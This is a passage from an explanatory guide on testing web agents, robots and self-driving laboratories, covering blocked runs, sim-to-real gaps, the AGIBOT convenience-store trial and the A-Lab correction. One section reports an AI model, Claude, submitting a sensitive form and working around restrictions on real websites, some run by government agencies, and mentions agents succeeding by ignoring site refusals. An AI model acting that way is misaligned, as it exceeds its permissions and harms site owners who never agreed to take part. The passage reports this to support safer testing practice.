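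The 18-point drop doesn't show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because the revision replaced easy tasks with harder ones, forbade agents to switch sites and tightened the scoring rules all at once. Nobody has measured how much each change contributed. Most of the paper's writers work at Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent. The paper's audit of the tasks is more convincing than its comparison of scores, because anyone can read the tasks and check the audit.

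### Whether to count blocked runs

Suppose a tester runs agent A on 200 tasks on live sites. Bot checks or outages block 40 of the runs, and the agent completes 120 of the other 160. The agent's success rate is 120 / 160 = 75% if the tester excludes the blocked runs, and 120 / 200 = 60% if the tester counts them as failures.

Both figures are correct. The 75% estimates how often the agent succeeds when it can use the site, which matters to a developer deciding whether to improve the model. The 60% estimates how often a customer who gives it such a task gets the task done. To get the 60%, multiply the 75% by the share of runs that were not blocked (0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60), as with the rejected photographs in the Thai clinics.

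The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent B is blocked in only 10 of its 200 runs and completes 133 of the remaining 190.

| | Blocked runs | Success, blocked runs excluded | Success, all runs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 of 200 | 75% | 60% |
| Agent B | 10 of 200 | 70% | 66.5% |

Agent A looks better if the tester excludes blocked runs, and agent B looks better if the tester counts them. Excluding blocked runs also means that the two agents are no longer scored on the same tasks. If the blocks were mostly on difficult travel sites, agent A's score leaves out some of the hardest tasks. To compare what the agents can do once they have access, the tester should use only the tasks on which neither agent was blocked.

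A report should therefore give both rates and the number of blocked runs. The tester also has to decide what counts as a block before seeing results, because it is easy to find an outside cause for a disappointing failure. *Emergence WebVoyager* lets evaluators repeat a run only when something outside the agent, such as a website outage, clearly caused the failure. Errors in the agent's reasoning or navigation and bugs in its software count as failures. A person may step in when a bot check appears on a site the task requires.

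These rules compare agents more fairly, but they move the result towards the 75% kind of figure. The tester should count each time a person steps in as an intervention, and log each repeated run. If a task's web page has disappeared for everyone, Akkil and colleagues suggest removing the task from the benchmark and recalculating all earlier scores without it.

Testers should also score how the agent responds when a site blocks it. Stopping and reporting the refusal is a safe stop. Testers shouldn't count a correct answer as a success if the agent got it by ignoring the refusal.

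### Scores from live sites

A benchmark can also exclude sites that block agents before any agent runs. In *CAP*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with 139 popular websites and dropped the 31 that block automated visitors or require a login, to avoid confusing an agent's lack of ability with a lack of access. That is a sensible reason, but for a customer who wants an agent that works on any popular website, the results leave out about a fifth of the candidate sites.

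The 420 tasks in *CAP* run on the remaining 108 live sites, and a typical task involves three of them. An agent might have to compare laptops in several shops and then check video reviews. The best agent, Manus, fully completed 8.0% of the 198 tasks used for testing.

People fully completed only 10.0% of the tasks when given an hour for each, so the agents' low score isn't evidence that live websites are harder for agents than for people. A task counts as fully completed only if every detail is right, and people typically failed by overlooking one requirement in a long list. With partial credit, Perplexity's Comet browser scored 48.0% and people scored 35.0%. Xu and colleagues tested the commercial agents in November and December 2025. They recommend reporting the test date with the score because the sites keep changing. They also tried to write and run each task within about a week.

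By contrast, *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) counted a run as failed even when a website had shut down or a tool had broken. Its 374 tasks come from questions that people had asked online, mostly in Chinese. The agent Manus completed 35.29% of the tasks, and people completed 69.25%. The agents tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed since.

The results for AWorld, an open-source harness in the same test, show how much the rule can affect a score. AWorld completed 58 tasks (15.51%), and instability stopped it on another 44 (11.76%). Excluding those 44 tasks would raise its success rate to 58 / 330 = 17.6%. Completing all of them would have raised it to 27.3%, still well below Manus. Instability could therefore account for up to 12 of the 20 points between the two.

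Li and colleagues add that people rarely ran into unstable tools. This steadier environment may explain part of the gap between people and agents. A tester could check this by having some people use the same browser connection and file tools as the agent.

### Testing on other people's websites

A mistaken purchase or message on a live site reaches someone who never agreed to take part in the test, whereas on a cloned site it disappears at the next reset. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude did things on real websites that it should not have, including submitting a sensitive form and working around restrictions. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and notified each agency involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During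 Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic has more experience testing agents than almost anyone, so a smaller team should not assume that its own live tests are harmless. It is safest to use live sites only for tasks that involve reading, and clones for anything that sends, buys, changes or deletes. The wording of a task also affects the risk. Akkil and colleagues changed "book" to "find" in the hotel task to make it clearer, which also makes an unwanted reservation less likely.

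For the live part, the tester can limit the browser to a list of approved sites, set the agent to stop at any refusal, and have a person monitor the run and end it if necessary. That person is another support and belongs in the inventory, because a ministry that later runs the same agent unattended will not have that protection.

A developer that gives up all live access can still use cloned sites and a proxy to test how its agent handles redesigns, banners and outages. But it will have to learn from others which obstacles real sites have added since it built the clones.

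## Test robots outside the simulator and the tuned workspace

Like a cloned website for a web agent, a robot simulator lets the tester run thousands of attempts, restore every object instantly and break nothing. The program under test is usually a policy, a trained model that turns camera images and an instruction such as "put the banana in the bowl" into movements. A policy that does well in simulation may fail on a physical arm, and even if it does well there, it may still need an engineer beside it to put the banana back. The tester has to measure how much performance drops on the physical arm separately from how much it drops without the engineer.

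### Why simulated and physical results differ

Physical contact is probably the hardest thing to simulate. A simulator calculates what happens when a gripper touches an object using values someone chose for weight, stiffness and friction, so it misses any change in a real surface that nobody thought to model. 东方财富网's *机器人便利店24小时“打工” 具身智能求解落地真实场景* (2026) describes a well-known Chinese shop chain that tried to have a robot sell goods at night. In summer, water condensed on the cold glass bottles, the robot kept dropping and smashing them, and the project failed.

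A simulated camera also stays clean and exactly where its settings put it, while a physical one can collect grease or work loose. Scoring is easier in simulation too. In X Square Robot's benchmark, described in the company's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026), the scoring program can read the simulator's internal state, which is not available to the policy. A physical table has no such record, so scoring requires a person or another camera.

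Delay matters because many simulators pause while the policy calculates its next movement, whereas a physical arm keeps moving. If 0.2 seconds pass between capturing an image and receiving the resulting command, a hand travelling at 25 centimetres a second moves 5 centimetres before the correction arrives, which is enough to miss a cup. Motors also lag behind their commands. X Square Robot's engineers adjusted their simulated arms until their movements matched those of the physical arms to within millimetres when both received the same commands.

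Appearance covers light, shadows, backgrounds and textures. In a Shanghai shop, a cleaning robot mistook the grain of a wooden table for a coffee stain and scrubbed it repeatedly, as 茶饮消息's *第一批打工的人形机器人，有的已经失业了* (2026) reports. A simulator with plain white tables would not have revealed this weakness.

The last difference is the variety of objects. In *RoboLab*, Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) supply about 300 objects for building simulated scenes, and they acknowledge that their tasks focus on rigid ones. A shop also sells deformable items, such as bags of sweets that hang from hooks and steamed buns whose skins can tear.

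Moving a policy to hardware changes all five conditions at once, so the tester can't tell which of them caused the drop in success. To find out, the tester can make the simulation worse one factor at a time, for instance by adding the 0.2-second delay measured on the real arm. The factor that brings simulated success closest to the physical result is the most likely cause, though two factors together can also cause a drop that neither causes alone.

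### Checking a simulator against physical robots

RoboLab contains 120 tabletop tasks, and Yang and colleagues ran each of five policies ten times on every task. All five had learned from DROID, a collection of recordings from physical robot arms, and the simulated arm and cameras copied the set-up used in those recordings. The policies are therefore unlikely to have simply learned the simulator's quirks. The best policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts.

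The researchers compared the RoboLab results with those from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run policies on real robots and judge which did better. RoboArena turns these judgments into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Four of the five policies had a rating: π0.5, π0-FAST, π0 and PaliGemma. Their success rates in RoboLab were 28.0%, 15.5%, 5.0% and 3.4%. RoboArena ranked them in the same order, so the Spearman correlation, which compares only the order, was 1.00. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores follow a straight line, was 0.68.

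Four policies can be ranked in only 24 ways, so two unrelated benchmarks would agree completely about 4% of the time. The agreement also depends on the order of the bottom two, π0 and PaliGemma, which were 1.6 points apart in simulation. That is about the margin of error even if all 1,200 attempts per policy were independent, and ten attempts at the same task are not independent. If those two had swapped places, the Spearman correlation would have been 0.80. The 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.99, so it doesn't establish even that the correlation is positive.

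Yang and colleagues put more weight on the order of the policies because one benchmark reports Elo ratings and the other success rates, and there is no reason to expect a linear relationship between them. That seems right. The result is reasonable evidence that RoboLab can separate a much better policy from a much worse one, which helps developers who want to discard weak versions before booking time on a real robot.

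The ranking doesn't show how often any of the policies would succeed on a physical robot. The four might succeed in 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of real attempts, or in 8%, 6%, 4% and 2%, and either set would match the simulated order. Elo ratings can't show this either, because they depend only on which policies beat which. The ranking also doesn't show that a robot could work unattended, since every attempt in RoboLab starts from a freshly arranged scene, regardless of how the previous one ended.

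*X2Real* instead reports a linear correlation of 0.84 between simulated and physical scores for one model trained only on real data. With only one model, the correlation is presumably across tasks. If so, it measures how well the simulator predicts which tasks will be hard for that model. But correlation ignores constant error, so a simulator that scored every task 30 points too high could still reach 1.00. A tester who wants to predict success rates should also report the average difference between simulated and physical results.

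### Changing one condition in simulation

A simulator is most useful when the tester wants to move a camera and leave everything else unchanged. Yang and colleagues did this with two simple tasks, putting a banana in a bowl and putting a banana and a cube in a bowl. The table gives success rates for three policies.

| Change to the scene | π0.5 | π0-FAST | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the light | 96.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
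| Strong shadows | 100.0% | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Dim light | 90.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Overexposed light | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Background | 85.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Objects moved within 10 cm | 95.0% | 55.0% | 22.5% |
| Objects moved within 30 cm | 62.5% | 35.0% | 17.5% |
| External camera moved | 85.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

The researchers' table has no row for the unchanged scene, so nobody can calculate a support gap from it. They write that new backgrounds and table textures lowered performance by less than 5%. For π0.5, that would mean a score of about 90% or lower in the unchanged scene, yet the policy scored 95% when the objects were moved by up to 10 centimetres. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because several of the percentages are consistent with as few as ten attempts.

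The rows can still be compared with one another. For π0.5, moving the wrist camera reduced success far more than any change in lighting. Only π0.5 had the 90–100% success rates that the researchers cite when they describe the models as robust to lighting. π0 failed every attempt in overexposed light but succeeded in 70% of attempts in dim light, which is odd enough to justify a second run with more attempts.

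The person who secures the wrist camera and checks its angle therefore belongs in the inventory of support. The person who lays out the objects does too, because the robot was most likely to succeed when the objects were about half a metre from its base.

The test of instruction wording has a proper baseline, because the scenes and goals stayed the same. Over the full set of tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 28.0% of attempts with the standard instructions and 15.3% with vague ones. The support gap for a clear instruction is 12.7 points, or almost half of the policy's successes with standard instructions.

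Robot policies also perform much better in familiar surroundings. In *X2Real*'s simulated tests, the best of four policies succeeded in 53.9% of attempts in settings like those it had trained on and 34.3% in unfamiliar ones, a drop of more than a third. Depending on the task, an unfamiliar setting could mean new lighting and table surfaces, new objects and instructions, or a different gripper and table height, so the overall drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

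### The people around a physical robot

Testing on hardware removes the simulator's errors, but people often supply its conveniences by hand. They fix the camera in place, put objects within reach, reset everything after each attempt, charge the robot and decide what counts as success. 紫牛新闻's *会吐槽“工作好难”还会调侃回应刁难，被全网围观的便利店“硅基打工人”咋样了？* (2026) likewise notes that people in laboratories can set the light, the positions of objects and the procedure in advance. 东方财富网 adds that many robot demonstrations still depend on engineers in the background who can take over or steer remotely.

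Resets are the easiest of these to overlook. They look like tidying up between measurements, but they stop one failure from causing the next. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of its attempts, and one failure in five leaves an obstruction it can't clear, such as a spilled drink. With a person resetting the scene, the robot completes about 95 of 100 tasks. Without one, each attempt has a 1% chance of ending the run, so the expected number of attempts is

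(1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) / 0.01 ≈ 63

and the robot completes about 0.95 × 63 ≈ 60 tasks. It is exactly as good at a single attempt as before. If it learned to clear half of the obstructions itself, it would complete about 75.

A tester can measure this directly by running the same list of tasks with a person resetting the scene and again with nobody touching it. Without resets, the attempts are not independent, because one spill can ruin all the later ones. The tester then has to carry out several runs and treat each run as one observation.

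The choice of success criteria can also make a robot look better than it is. In one of RoboLab's successful runs, the policy put an orange it should have left alone in the bin. The run passed the final check because the requested objects had reached the right place, but a shop might count it as a failure. The tester should write the criteria before the first attempt and include a list of things the robot must not disturb. Someone who doesn't know which condition a video comes from should then apply the criteria.

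Robots can perform well in factories once people have tuned the workspace. CnTechPost's *Agibot G2 achieves zero errors in 8-hour continuous factory operation* (2026) reports that a G2, a humanoid made by the Chinese company AGIBOT, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at a tablet factory in Nanchang, averaging about 13 seconds per task. The run followed 36 hours of on-site debugging, and the project took four months from start to deployment.

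In June, AGIBOT (2026) announced that its robots had worked for more than 64 hours over six days at the same factory and completed 64,828 tasks with a success rate of 99.99%. 紫牛新闻's *机器人工厂实地打工！智元精灵G2六天全透明直播产线作业成功率99.99%* (2026) gives the same rate for the six days but only 17,625 operations. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a task. A rate of 99.99% would mean six or seven failures in the larger count and about two in the smaller. The article also reports that the robots needed no *continuous* human intervention, so they may have had occasional help.

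This is very good reliability, and a manufacturer with a similar line can take the figure seriously. But by then the robots had been on that line since March, with fixed stations, a steady rhythm and test cabinets that exchanged signals with them. The figure can't be applied to a place without such preparation.

### Homes the robot has never seen

Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that robots running π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the model's training data. The same policy later scored only 28.0% in RoboLab, but the tasks, robots and scoring all differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

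A test in a new home takes the robot out of its familiar room, but the people who bring it, choose which rooms it works in and start each attempt may still be there, and the report should list them. The tester should also count homes rather than attempts, because the kitchen next door may have darker worktops and drawers that stick. The tester should run the same chores in the home where engineers tuned the robot and in perhaps ten others, allow the same limited set-up time in each new home, and report each new home's result beside the result from the original home.

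### The AGIBOT shop trial

A shop is harder in some ways because customers walk through it and move the goods. On 2 November 2026, AGIBOT live-streamed six of its G2 robots working a 24-hour shift, starting at 10 a.m., in a working convenience store in Shanghai. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) gives one of the fuller accounts in English.

Four of the six robots "passed probation", a verdict on how well they did their jobs. According to 新智元's *全网200万人爆笑围观，6个机器人熬夜极限pk，4台卷王成功上岸* (2026), a presenter playing a personnel director judged them on time on duty, number of services, performance across four shifts and customers' ratings. All six worked, so the verdict doesn't mean that four worked for 24 hours without help and two broke down.

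| Robot's job | Tasks | Problems reported | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting customers | 683 | None of note | Passed |
| Fetching and delivering goods | 369 | Handed over a drink too roughly | Passed |
| Making coffee | 147 | Order status not updated at a busy time | Passed |
| Serving hot food | 126 | Tore a bun, dropped a corn cob | Passed |
| Patrolling and restocking | 277 | Waited for instructions, too slow for the shop | Failed |
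| Clearing tables | 128 | Left the shop, scrubbed wood grain | Failed |

The total of 1,730 tasks is the company's own count (孙 and 游, 2026, *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*). Greetings make up 39% of it. The 277 patrols and restocks form one category, so walking past full shelves may count as much as refilling an empty one. The total leaves out requests that the robots received but failed to complete, so there is no success rate.

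Ren Guanghui, an AGIBOT vice president, told reporters that the company also tracked first-attempt success, human takeovers, recovery time and availability. These are the right measures, but the AGIBOT results that Gasgoo relays are counts of tasks, customers and viewers. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether individual robots needed charging breaks, maintenance or human assistance.

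新智元 describes technical experts on site acting as mentors. Technicians also mentioned that they had caught the fetching robot "slacking" and had given it a timed patrol function. The article doesn't specify whether they did this before the trial, as preparation, or during the 24 hours. Doing it during the trial would be an important intervention, because it would have changed how the robot behaved for the rest of the run.

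The night shift, which runs almost nine hours from 22:00 to 06:55, comes closest to an unattended test. 新智元 reports that no human shop manager was present, and 东方财富网 describes the robots as working with nobody there, but an engineer could still have been watching remotely. According to TechSpot, the cleaning robot came across a full rubbish bin during this shift, left its route and went out of the shop.

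That failure showed that the robot depended on someone who normally empties the bin, a support that an inventory could easily miss. Until the bin filled up, the robot appeared to be clearing tables on its own, and the 128 tasks it completed didn't reveal that it lacked a workable plan for a full bin. It could have stopped safely by staying in the shop and reporting that the bin was full.

The coffee robot's fault is easier to miss because the customer may well have received the coffee. 茶饮消息 reports that an order's status was not written back to the system during a busy period. If the screen still shows the order as open, another robot or a member of staff could make it again. Someone watching the video would count the order as a success, and would find the fault only by comparing the video with the order records.

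Press accounts also contradict one another on basic events. 茶饮消息 writes that the restocking robot waited for an instruction when a shelf had gaps, while 紫牛新闻 reported on the first day that the robot noticed gaps and started restocking without a prompt. 茶饮消息 also writes that the cleaning robot nearly threw away a customer's food, while 新智元 writes that it did throw the food away. The accounts may describe different moments, which a public log with times and video would have confirmed or ruled out.

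Invited guests also made the robots' tasks harder on purpose. They asked for sugar-free cola when the ordinary kind looked almost the same, jumbled a shelf of chewing gum and stood in the robots' way. These are good tests, and the robots reportedly handled them well. But the tests weren't scheduled, and there was no matching period without disturbances, so they can't show how much such disturbances reduce the robots' performance.

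Despite these gaps, the trial put six robots among real customers for a day and let the public see them fail, which a polished demonstration video would not have done. Ren was cautious about when robots might work unsupervised on a large scale. According to 东方财富网, he told reporters that the robots still had to cope with rare faults and adapt to a new shop from few examples, and that the business case depended on how many robots one maintenance worker could look after.

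### A protocol for a long unattended trial

The following plan is for a shop, but it also works for a home, a warehouse or a hospital corridor. It works for a laboratory too, with the extra checks that chemicals and instruments require.

1. Choose a place that nobody has used for training or tuning. Record every hour that people spend mapping it, fixing cameras, moving furniture and labelling shelves. Rehearsals in a simulator count as preparation too. AGIBOT, for example, uses its own simulation platform, Genie Sim, before deployment.

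2. Freeze the software when the set-up ends. AGIBOT's control system is designed to store lessons from a day's successes and failures for later use. Learning of this kind can continue, since the system does it without help, but any change that an engineer makes counts as an intervention.

3. Fix the flow of work in advance, with the mix and timing of an ordinary day. Calculate the success rate over every task requested, including those the robot never started. Otherwise a robot that stands still through the lunch rush loses nothing.

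4. Reset nothing. A dropped corn cob stays on the floor until the robot picks it up, and a full bin stays full. The robot charges itself or runs flat. Deliveries that the shop would receive anyway can continue, but they go into the inventory.

5. Write down a stopping rule before the start. The run might end after 72 hours, after one hour in which tasks were waiting and the robot completed none, or when someone presses the emergency stop. If it ends early, the remaining tasks count as not completed.

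6. Give one observer the power to stop the robot, and allow its use only to prevent injury, fire or serious damage. The observer should watch from another room if that is safe, because staff who stand nearby tend to help without noticing.

7. Log every intervention with the time, the person, the action, the minutes it took and whether the robot had asked for it. This includes remote commands, restarts and help from customers. An intervention doesn't have to end the run, but the report should state when the first one occurred, since the unattended part of the trial ended there. The log also supplies the raw data for measuring human help.

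8. Check the results against independent records. Compare the order system with the video and count the stock before and after. Score correct results, safe stops and silent failures separately, and note any damage.

9. Repeat the trial in the same place with the usual staff present, under the same flow of work. Alternate attended and unattended days, so that a busy Saturday doesn't fall on only one side. The difference in success rates is the support gap for having people there.

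Companies need to announce the number of runs and the stopping rule beforehand, then report every run. Suppose a robot has a 30% chance of getting through a day without help. A company that tries five times has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% chance of at least one day without help, and a video of that day would look like proof that the robot can work alone.

One day without help is weak evidence, even if nobody chose that day for its result. Ten in a row are much better evidence, but a robot that needs help on about one day in four would still manage that about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Needing help one day in four may be too often for a shop that plans to leave the building locked overnight, but acceptable for one with a clerk asleep upstairs.

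A clerk who works alone at night also has no manager to ask and nobody else to clean up a spill. Having a clerk work a few such shifts, with the same stock and flow of orders as the robot, would show how much of the loss comes from the robot and how much from working alone in a busy shop.

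## Audit a laboratory that is said to run itself

A self-driving laboratory combines robots that run experiments with software that reads the results and chooses the next one. Some have run for weeks, but like a shop robot on a night shift, they may depend on people whom the reports hardly mention. Their results are also harder to check than whether a customer got a coffee, because nobody can tell by looking whether the powder in a crucible is the intended compound.

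The audit consists of four questions:

1. Who chose the search space, meaning the materials, recipes or settings that the laboratory could try?
2. Who stocked and cleaned the laboratory?
3. Who recovered it from faults?
4. Who established that the result was true?

For each question, the auditor records what the system did and what people did, because both usually contribute. Researchers normally explain in a paper's methods section how they narrowed the search. Purchase orders and door-access records show when someone restocked, and the alert history shows who responded to faults. To check the result, someone has to reanalyse the raw measurements without the laboratory's own software.

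### What the levels of autonomy leave out

Researchers often grade self-driving laboratories on a five-level scale modelled on the one for self-driving cars. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026) lists the levels as assisted operation, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. At level IV, high autonomy, experiments go from design to analysis with "minimal human intervention". Wu and colleagues place five platforms at this level, including Berkeley's A-Lab and Ada, a Canadian laboratory that makes thin films.

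The definition of level IV sets no numerical limit for "minimal". An early version of Ada needed new supplies after seven samples, while A-Lab ran for 17 days with people restocking it, yet both are at level IV. The definition covers designing, performing and analysing experiments, so a laboratory can meet it even if people chose the targets, washed the equipment and rechecked the findings.

A high level also gives little information about what happens when something goes wrong. Wu and colleagues note that current designs often rely on near-perfect automation, with robot arms programmed to find each object in an exact place. A chemist who wants to leave the laboratory unattended from Friday to Monday needs a separate answer to each of the four questions, which a single grade can't provide.

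### How A-Lab works, and who helps it

A-Lab makes inorganic powders by heating mixtures of simpler ones, called precursors. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%.

For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposes up to five sets of precursors, and another model proposes a temperature. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and place it in an X-ray diffractometer. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Software compares the pattern with those calculated for known and predicted crystals and estimates how much of the sample is the target. If the target makes up no more than half, a planning program uses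 the reactions observed so far to suggest other precursors. A-Lab tried 355 recipes, and 37% produced their target.

The researchers chose the search space. They started with the Materials Project, a database of computed materials, and excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, along with classes that are awkward to handle, such as sulfides. They also removed compositions that they found in collections of published syntheses, which left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of these would be stable in air, and the researchers selected 58 for which precursors were readily available. These choices were sensible for a first trial, but they mean that the 71% applies to compounds that were predicted to be stable and whose ingredients were easy to get.

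People also stocked the laboratory and did some of the cleaning. Before each campaign, they loaded the vials, grinding balls, crucibles and bottles of powder. They cleaned the X-ray sample holders by hand when the clean ones ran out. They also refilled powders when necessary, without having to stop the robots. The passage describing these jobs doesn't include the hours or number of visits, so an inventory would have to list the amount of labor as unknown.

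*AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a review that compares laboratories on Earth with those in orbit, lists handling hardware problems as part of A-Lab's remaining manual work. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes how this worked in June 2026. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty precursor bottle stops the work, and the robots can't always restart it. A sleeping graduate student then gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. A photo caption in the same article describes the laboratory as running at all hours with "no humans required".

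Stopping safely and calling for help is much better than carrying on with a spilled sample. But the student is on call, so the laboratory's overnight output depends partly on how soon the student wakes up.

People helped with the chemistry too. After the 17 days, the researchers reground some failed samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, which produced two more targets. They reported these separately, as evidence that small changes could raise the success rate to 74%. *AI for Science in Space* notes that A-Lab's machines could already grind, heat and move samples, but that its planning program did not include this extra treatment as an option. The lab may therefore have needed only a few more lines in a procedure to do this work itself, although nobody had shown that the robots could carry out the whole sequence.

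Szymanski and colleagues also gave a figure of 78% (43 of 55), which counts the two extra successes and leaves out three targets whose predicted stability was probably wrong. It's a fair estimate of what better calculations could achieve, but a laboratory working alone would still have used furnace time on those three.

### Whether the compounds were real, and whether they were new

Soon after the paper appeared in November 2023, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, criticised its analysis on X. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then wrote a fuller critique, in which they concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Chemistry World (2024) reported their two main objections.

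The first concerned compositional disorder. In many solids, atoms of two elements share the same positions more or less at random, like red and white tiles laid in a regular grid in no particular order. Such arrangements are hard to compute, and all the predicted structures were ordered. According to Palgrave, two thirds of the predictions were ordered versions of compounds already known in disordered form. If so, the database listed them as new only because it had assigned each element to its own positions.

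The critics also questioned how A-Lab had identified its products. Its software used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed crystal structure until the calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one. If the fit is poor, a wrong compound can look right. Palgrave called the quality of the work "completely novice human level" and said it had led to some misidentifications. Susan Latturner of Florida State University thought the approach worthy of high-level publication, but said many of the products had identical patterns. She concluded that a knowledgeable person would have to check such a laboratory's products until its software could handle mixed positions.

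Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with further data that he said confirmed the syntheses. He agreed that a person could refine the patterns better, but wrote that the aim was to show "what an autonomous laboratory can achieve", not what the best human can do outside it. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the software's identifications part of the result, so errors in them count against the laboratory.

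Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues corrected the paper in 2026. *Author Correction* reports that they analysed the X-ray patterns again by hand and that reviewers assessed the new analysis. The team removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone.

| | 2023 paper | After the correction |
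|---|---|---|
| Targets attempted | 58 | 57 |
| Targets made | 41 | 36 |
| Success rate | 71% | 63% |
| Experiments | 355 | 353 |
| Meaning of "novel" | Most targets had no known earlier synthesis | New to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science |

The authors wrote that they had meant only that the materials were new to the platform, and that readers had misinterpreted the claim of novelty. The 2023 text partly supports them, because it explains "new to the lab" as absent from the training data of the programs that propose recipes. But the same sentence adds that 52 of the 58 targets had no previous synthesis reports as far as the authors knew, and the abstract used "novel compounds" without that limit. Taking "novel" to mean new to science was therefore a normal reading. The correction also gives the paper's title with "inorganic materials" in place of "novel materials".

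The correction keeps most of the claim about synthesis but withdraws the claim about discovery. Robots and software still made 36 specified powders in 17 days, many of them within the first few attempts, which is a considerable achievement. That is encouraging for a company that wants to make a known list of powders, but one that wants to patent new powders would need a chemist to search the literature and check the structures.

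It also gives a rough estimate of the value of human checking. Without the new analysis, four of the 40 remaining successes, or 10%, would still have a label that the evidence doesn't support. That rate may be acceptable when a laboratory is screening candidates that someone will test again, but it is too high for a list of discoveries.

| Question | What A-Lab did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
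| Search space | Proposed recipes for given targets | Set the limits and chose the 58 targets |
| Stocking and cleaning | Weighed powders and moved samples | Loaded supplies, refilled powders, cleaned sample holders |
| Faults | Stopped and sent alerts | Looked through the cameras and tried to fix the problem |
| Truth of the result | Identified compounds from X-ray patterns | Redid poor fits, searched the literature, analysed reported successes again |

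Before the run, an auditor can add samples of known composition to the queue, including a disordered compound and a mixture that never reacted, and compare the software's answers with the known ones. Afterwards, an independent laboratory can examine a random selection of the products with a second technique. The selection should include reported failures, because if the software fails to detect a target compound that was made, the robots will try other recipes unnecessarily.

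### What people still do in other laboratories

Like A-Lab, Ada needs supplies. Its first reported set-up prepared and tested organic thin films and needed restocking after seven samples. A later one, for a different kind of film, ran about 40 to 60 experiments before restocking. If each experiment took an hour, someone would have to visit the first set-up every working day, while the second could run through most of a weekend. The figures come from different equipment and different work, so they don't measure the effect of any one improvement. *AI for Science in Space* adds that a larger store of consumables lets a campaign run longer but doesn't improve its choice of experiments.

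Long campaigns can include a lot of human work. In *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2022) used a two-armed robot to look for better ways of turning cells into a specialised type. The robot tested 143 sets of conditions over 111 days. People prepared and loaded materials, took samples and images, and carried out the biological tests that followed. The search was productive, but the project's 111-day length doesn't show how long the robot could run alone.

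eVOLVER, a system that grows many small cultures of cells at once, shows how automating one chore can leave another. When cells began to form films on the glass, its developers had it move cultures to fresh vials and sterilise its own tubing. In that experiment, someone still had to replace the used vials every day.

Faults in eVOLVER take more work to fix. According to *Long-term evolution of proliferating cells using the eVOLVER platform*, vials often fail through contamination or leaks, so the operators freeze samples of all the cultures at regular intervals. When a vial fails, they pause the whole experiment, insert a new vial and restart that culture from a frozen sample. Each glass vial also affects the optical reading that eVOLVER uses to estimate cell numbers, so an operator turns the new vial by hand until the reading for plain growth medium is close to zero. A careless repair could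 therefore restart the culture but spoil the measurements.

| Laboratory | Reported run | Support that remained |
|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | 353 experiments in 17 days | Choice of targets, refills, cleaning, faults, checking |
| Ada, first set-up | 7 samples | Restocking |
| Ada, later set-up | About 40–60 experiments | Restocking |
| Kanda and colleagues | 143 conditions in 111 days | Preparation, loading, sampling, imaging, biological tests |
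| eVOLVER | Continuous culture | Daily vial replacement, restarts after leaks or contamination |

A buyer can't use the table to rank the laboratories, because growing cells for weeks and baking powder for four hours are different jobs. But the buyer can use the last column to work out which staff to keep. To fairly compare two laboratories that do the same job, the auditor would count the experiments each completes from one full load of supplies, with the door closed.

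### Three kinds of bad result

When an experiment produces nothing useful, the laboratory may still have learned something, or it may have broken down. *AI for Science in Space* distinguishes three cases.

- A **valid negative result** means that the experiment ran properly, the measurement was sound and the desired product did not form. When A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, every attempt gave a different compound, LaMnO₃. This was useful, because it suggested that the calculations had misjudged which of the two was stable.
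- An **invalid measurement** means that the product may or may not be there, but the reading can't settle it. A dirty sample holder or a wrong interpretation of an X-ray pattern can cause this.
- An **operational failure** means that the experiment did not take place as planned, for example because a rack jammed or a tube was blocked.

The distinction matters most when software uses the results to choose the next experiment. Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation for this. The program fits a statistical model to past results, predicts the outcomes of untried settings, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and picks a setting that looks promising or informative. It cannot distinguish a zero caused by a jammed rack from a real experimental result.

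Suppose an optimiser is looking for the furnace temperature that gives the highest yield.

| Temperature | What happened | Actual or likely yield | Recorded if every bad result is zero | Correct record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 °C | Normal run | 30% | 30% | 30% |
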